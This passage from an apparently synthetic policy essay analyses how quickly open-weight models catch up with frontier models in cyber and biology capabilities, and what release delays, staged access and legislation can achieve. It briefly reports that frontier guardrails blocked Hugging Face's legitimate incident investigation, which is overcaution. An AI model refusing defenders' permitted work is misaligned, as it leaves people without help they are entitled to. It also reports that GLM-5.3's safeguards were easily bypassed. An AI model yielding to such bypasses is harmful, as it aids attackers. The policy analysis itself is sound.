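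The lag might not stay the same. Suppose open-weight developers trail by a constant factor in task length instead. Then the formula runs the other way:

lag = doubling time × log₂(ratio)

If a developer's models always manage tasks half as long as the leader's, that developer is 4.7 months behind at AISI's February rate, and three months behind if task length doubles every three months. As long as the gap stays at half, faster progress shortens the time that safeguards on frontier models alone buy.

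AISI's figures don't clearly support either a constant lag or a constant ratio between frontier and open-weight models, because both fell. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. If there was one doubling every 4.7 months throughout, the ratio fell from between 2.4 and 4.4 to between 1.8 and 2.8.

A sudden jump at the frontier should lengthen the window for a while. If a closed model can do tasks twice as long as the trend predicted, and the task length open-weight models can handle keeps doubling every 4.7 months, they need an extra 4.7 months to match it. Mythos Preview looked like such a jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* concludes that it was a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws. GLM-5.3 still came close on finished exploits within five months, so the jump added little time there. It may have added more on whole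 attacks.

These conversions also need some care. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's set, so AISI can no longer measure well how long a task they can handle. A model that handles tasks twice as long also isn't necessarily twice as dangerous, since an attacker may need only a short task.

### Windows in biology

Open-weight models seem to catch up with closed models on standard laboratory knowledge about as quickly as they do in hacking. Kimi K3, which slightly outscored GPT-5.5 on the molecular biology test, became downloadable 95 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. An earlier closed model may have reached that score first, which would make the gap longer. Judging by the World Class Biology scores, the gap was probably more than seven months for rare expert knowledge.

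The ability that worries people most is giving beginners practical help, and its window is harder to date. In early 2025, OpenAI wrote in the system card for Deep Research, its research tool, that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. If the window opened then, and if skill in biology follows general ability, it had closed about eleven months later, by January 2026, when Kimi K2.5 matched o3 on Epoch AI's general index. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 gives some reason to think the help was still modest at both dates, so the window that closed may have been for a weaker ability than the one people feared.

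A longer lag on knowledge would change the answer mostly for single machines. If recall of rare facts depends on a model's size, as Li found, the single-machine window lasts until home hardware can hold a larger model. Between the RTX 4090 of October 2022 and the RTX 5090 of January 2025, the largest model that fits on the best consumer card grew from about 27 billion to about 40 billion parameters. At that pace, capacity doubles roughly every four years, and a card that could hold 1.6 trillion parameters, 40 times as many, would be about two decades away. Two cards are weak evidence of a trend, so this estimate is useful only because it is much longer than the 6 to 12 month lag measured for general ability.

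If small models can use a search tool or a private library, safeguards on frontier models could delay dangerous uses for less time, closer to the time small models take to catch up in reasoning, perhaps a year. The exception is uses that depend on knowledge scattered across many papers.

The lag between frontier and open-weight models determines which defences arrive in time. Suppose a law takes two years from proposal to enforcement. If the ability it guards against reaches open-weight models in four months, the law leaves 20 months uncovered, and if that takes a year, it leaves 12. If small models continue to lack knowledge of rare biology for many years, anyone who wants that knowledge from an open-weight model will have to run a very large one, mostly on rented hardware. Asking hosting companies to watch for misuse would then be much more useful in biology than in hacking, where the skill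 may reach home computers next year.

### Why a release is final

The developer of a closed model can withdraw it within days, even after release. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before offering its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

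No order could withdraw GLM-5.3 from use, because copies sit on private machines in many countries. By publishing the weights, Z.ai also gave up the ability to repair a safeguard after someone finds a way around it, a loss AISI counts as permanent. Kumari reports that Anthropic could weaken GLM-5.3's refusals while the model still performed most of its normal tasks. Better harnesses can improve a model long after its release, so a test on release day may understate what people can do with it a year later.

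This permanence is also a large part of why open weights are useful. A company that builds on them knows that no supplier can change or retire the model. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models for countries without a frontier developer, as one hedge against losing access the way Anthropic's foreign customers did. Anyone arguing about releasing weights has to consider this benefit together with the misuse risk, because both come from the weights being permanent.

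Developers have reason to be cautious about when they publish a model, because they can't take it back. When nobody yet knows how dangerous a model is, a short wait has little downside and leaves the developer free to publish later or not at all.

### What defenders can do before the window closes

Repairing software is the most direct use of the time. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. A discovery protects nobody until a maintainer writes a repair and users install it, and repairs can lag far behind discoveries. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it said its models and expert reviewers had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source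 projects, of which 53 were public. The rest were under embargo while Z.ai notified the projects. Clearing them in the two weeks before Z.ai published the weights would have meant handling about 170 a day.

Once the weights come out, anyone can point the same model at the same projects and may find the flaws that are still unrepaired. Four or five months is a long time to repair one bug, but a short time to repair thousands in projects that volunteers maintain. It is even less adequate for hospitals and water companies running old equipment that nobody updates.

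Biology needs longer windows because its vulnerabilities are, in Teran's words, "drastically harder to patch". The most concrete measure is for companies that make DNA to order to check who each customer is and compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. This screening is voluntary in the United States, but the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced on 4 February 2026, would make it compulsory. Teran reports that the bill could miss a harmful design that resembles nothing on the list, because it relies on similarity to known sequences, and that some proposals would screen for what a sequence does instead. Teran also reports that it was unclear in the spring whether Congress would pass the bill within 18 months.

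By the dates above, the bill appeared about a year after OpenAI's warning and some weeks after an open-weight model caught up with o3. Screening is still worth setting up after a window closes, because it acts on the physical material and works the same way whichever model the customer used. That makes it a better choice than any measure that depends on controlling models.

The third option is staged access, which lets defenders use a new model before everyone else, as Project Glasswing did. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic chose this route because Mythos Preview could combine separate weaknesses into complete attacks as well as find them. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their models most capable of hacking.

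Staged access has a weakness, which is that somebody has to decide who counts as a defender. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff wanted an AI model to help investigate. Guardrails on the American frontier models blocked their requests, so they used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that was months behind, according to Axios. Safeguards on frontier models give defenders time, but they can also hinder defenders during that time.

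### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai combined several of these measures when it launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The model was better at finding and exploiting flaws than the company had expected, so Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Selected security partners could use the model's hacking skills in controlled environments, and maintainers of open-source projects could have a GLM model scan their code. The company said releasing the weights would help defenders, who "must also have an open shield", but acknowledged that it could not control what people did with them afterwards.

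The delay lengthened the open-weight window for finished exploits from 129 days to 143, an increase of 11%. This slightly overstates the gain, because customers could use the model through Z.ai's paid services during the two-week delay.

The hardening seems to have achieved little. A month after the release, Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked on the Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and designed the tests, but even if the true rate were much lower, the safeguards would not stop a determined attacker. The licence also requires a security review by Z.ai for some companies that offer the model as a service and earn more than a set amount, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*. A criminal running a private copy would ignore this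 requirement, though it could give Z.ai some influence over large hosts while most users still depend on them.

Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* answered that the alarm might exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 had finished none of the 41 exploits in the institutes' tests. That was reasonable evidence in August, but it is much weaker now because GLM-5.3 finished exploits when Anthropic tested it. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the lax safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, but acknowledged that defenders benefit too.

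Events in the same week gave some support to those who are worried. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This doesn't prove that attackers have moved to open-weight models, because "open-source agent" may mean only the software around a model.

### Restrict, delay or release

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner makes the most developed case against long-term restriction. She is answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. Like them, she expects AI to make very harmful attacks easier and people to attempt them, and she thinks society isn't ready.

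Her objection depends on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers the most advanced systems at a given time, which need enormous computing clusters that a government can track. A fixed-capability target is a set ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The cost of reaching a fixed capability falls quickly once somebody has reached it, so a government trying to contain it has to watch ever more people with ever smaller machines. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until anyone with a large plot of land is a suspect. Because misuse is a fixed-capability problem, she thinks an indefinite ban would be both ineffective and oppressive.

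The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that nuclear nonproliferation took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium. Published model weights have no such physical bottleneck.

Instead of a ban, Toner proposes using the gap as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which governments know what attackers will soon be able to do. Her suggestions include training critical infrastructure operators, building the newest models into defensive software, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing vaccine production. She says she is no expert in either field and offers these as a sketch. She also favours lengthening the buffer, with short delays before open release so that it ends later and better forecasting, including trials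 of how much models help people, so that it starts earlier. Good forecasting could make the time until defenders can act, as defined above, zero or even negative.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of the decline over time in the computing needed to train a model to a given level. An access effect lets developers with smaller budgets reach a level that only the richest could reach before. A performance effect lets the richest go further with the budget they already have. The largest investor therefore discovers a dangerous capability first, and others reach it later, while the leader moves on to more advanced ones.

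A simple version shows how much time a difference in budgets buys. If the computing needed for a given level halves every h months, a developer with a budget k times smaller than the leader's gets there later by:

delay = h × log₂ k

With a halving time of six months (an invented figure), a developer with a quarter of the leader's budget is 12 months behind. Halving its chips adds six months, and halving them again adds another six. Chip controls could thus lengthen the delay appreciably but not make it permanent, which fits Toner's view that they suit frontier targets better.

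An attacker doesn't have to train a model if any developer reaches the dangerous level of capability and publishes the weights. The open-weight window therefore depends on the best-funded developer willing to release, however poor the attackers are. Z.ai and Moonshot AI were in that position in 2026. If either had stopped publishing its strongest models, the window might have lengthened by months, while the same decision by a weaker developer would have had no effect.

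Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues reach a conclusion close to Toner's in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argue that controlling who has advanced models becomes less feasible as more organisations learn to build them, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They therefore urge work on reducing the harm that a given level of spread would cause, as a complement to controls on the models themselves.

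Those who favour restriction have a good reply, which is that adaptation can't keep up if abilities arrive quickly enough, and Toner concedes much of it. She writes that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, or that infrastructure operators might prove very slow to change, and that she wouldn't like the odds if several such threats arrived within a few years. She describes a lag of months or years for open releases, and a couple of years before an ability runs on a gaming chip, so the windows of about four and five months measured in 2026 seem to be at the short end of what she had in mind. Her argument still shows that a permanent ban is unworkable, but not that four months is enough time to adapt, and a serious defender of adaptation in late 2026 ought to want longer delays than Z.ai's.

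Proposals in Congress would bind AI developers, while the administration's programme is voluntary. A Senate draft would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill in November that would make developers give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a powerful model before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported in August that the administration's programme would leave out open models.

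Other proposals target Chinese models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Another Gottheimer bill would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices. Officials have also discussed making companies disclose their use of such models, but have stopped short of restricting them, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. These measures might reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers, but they would do almost nothing to prevent misuse, because criminals would not disclose which models they use.

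Reviewing either a closed or an open-weight model for 30 to 60 days before release could add roughly a quarter to a half to the 111 days between Mythos Preview and Kimi K3. Reviewing a closed model would let defenders start preparing earlier if the agency passed them its findings, and reviewing an open-weight model would make the window end later. Exempting open-weight models would give up that delay for the only releases that nobody can reverse. The one decent argument for the exemption is that open-weight models seldom do anything that closed models haven't already done. The larger obstacle to reviewing open-weight models is that the strongest ones in these tests came from Chinese companies, whose releases an American review couldn't delay.
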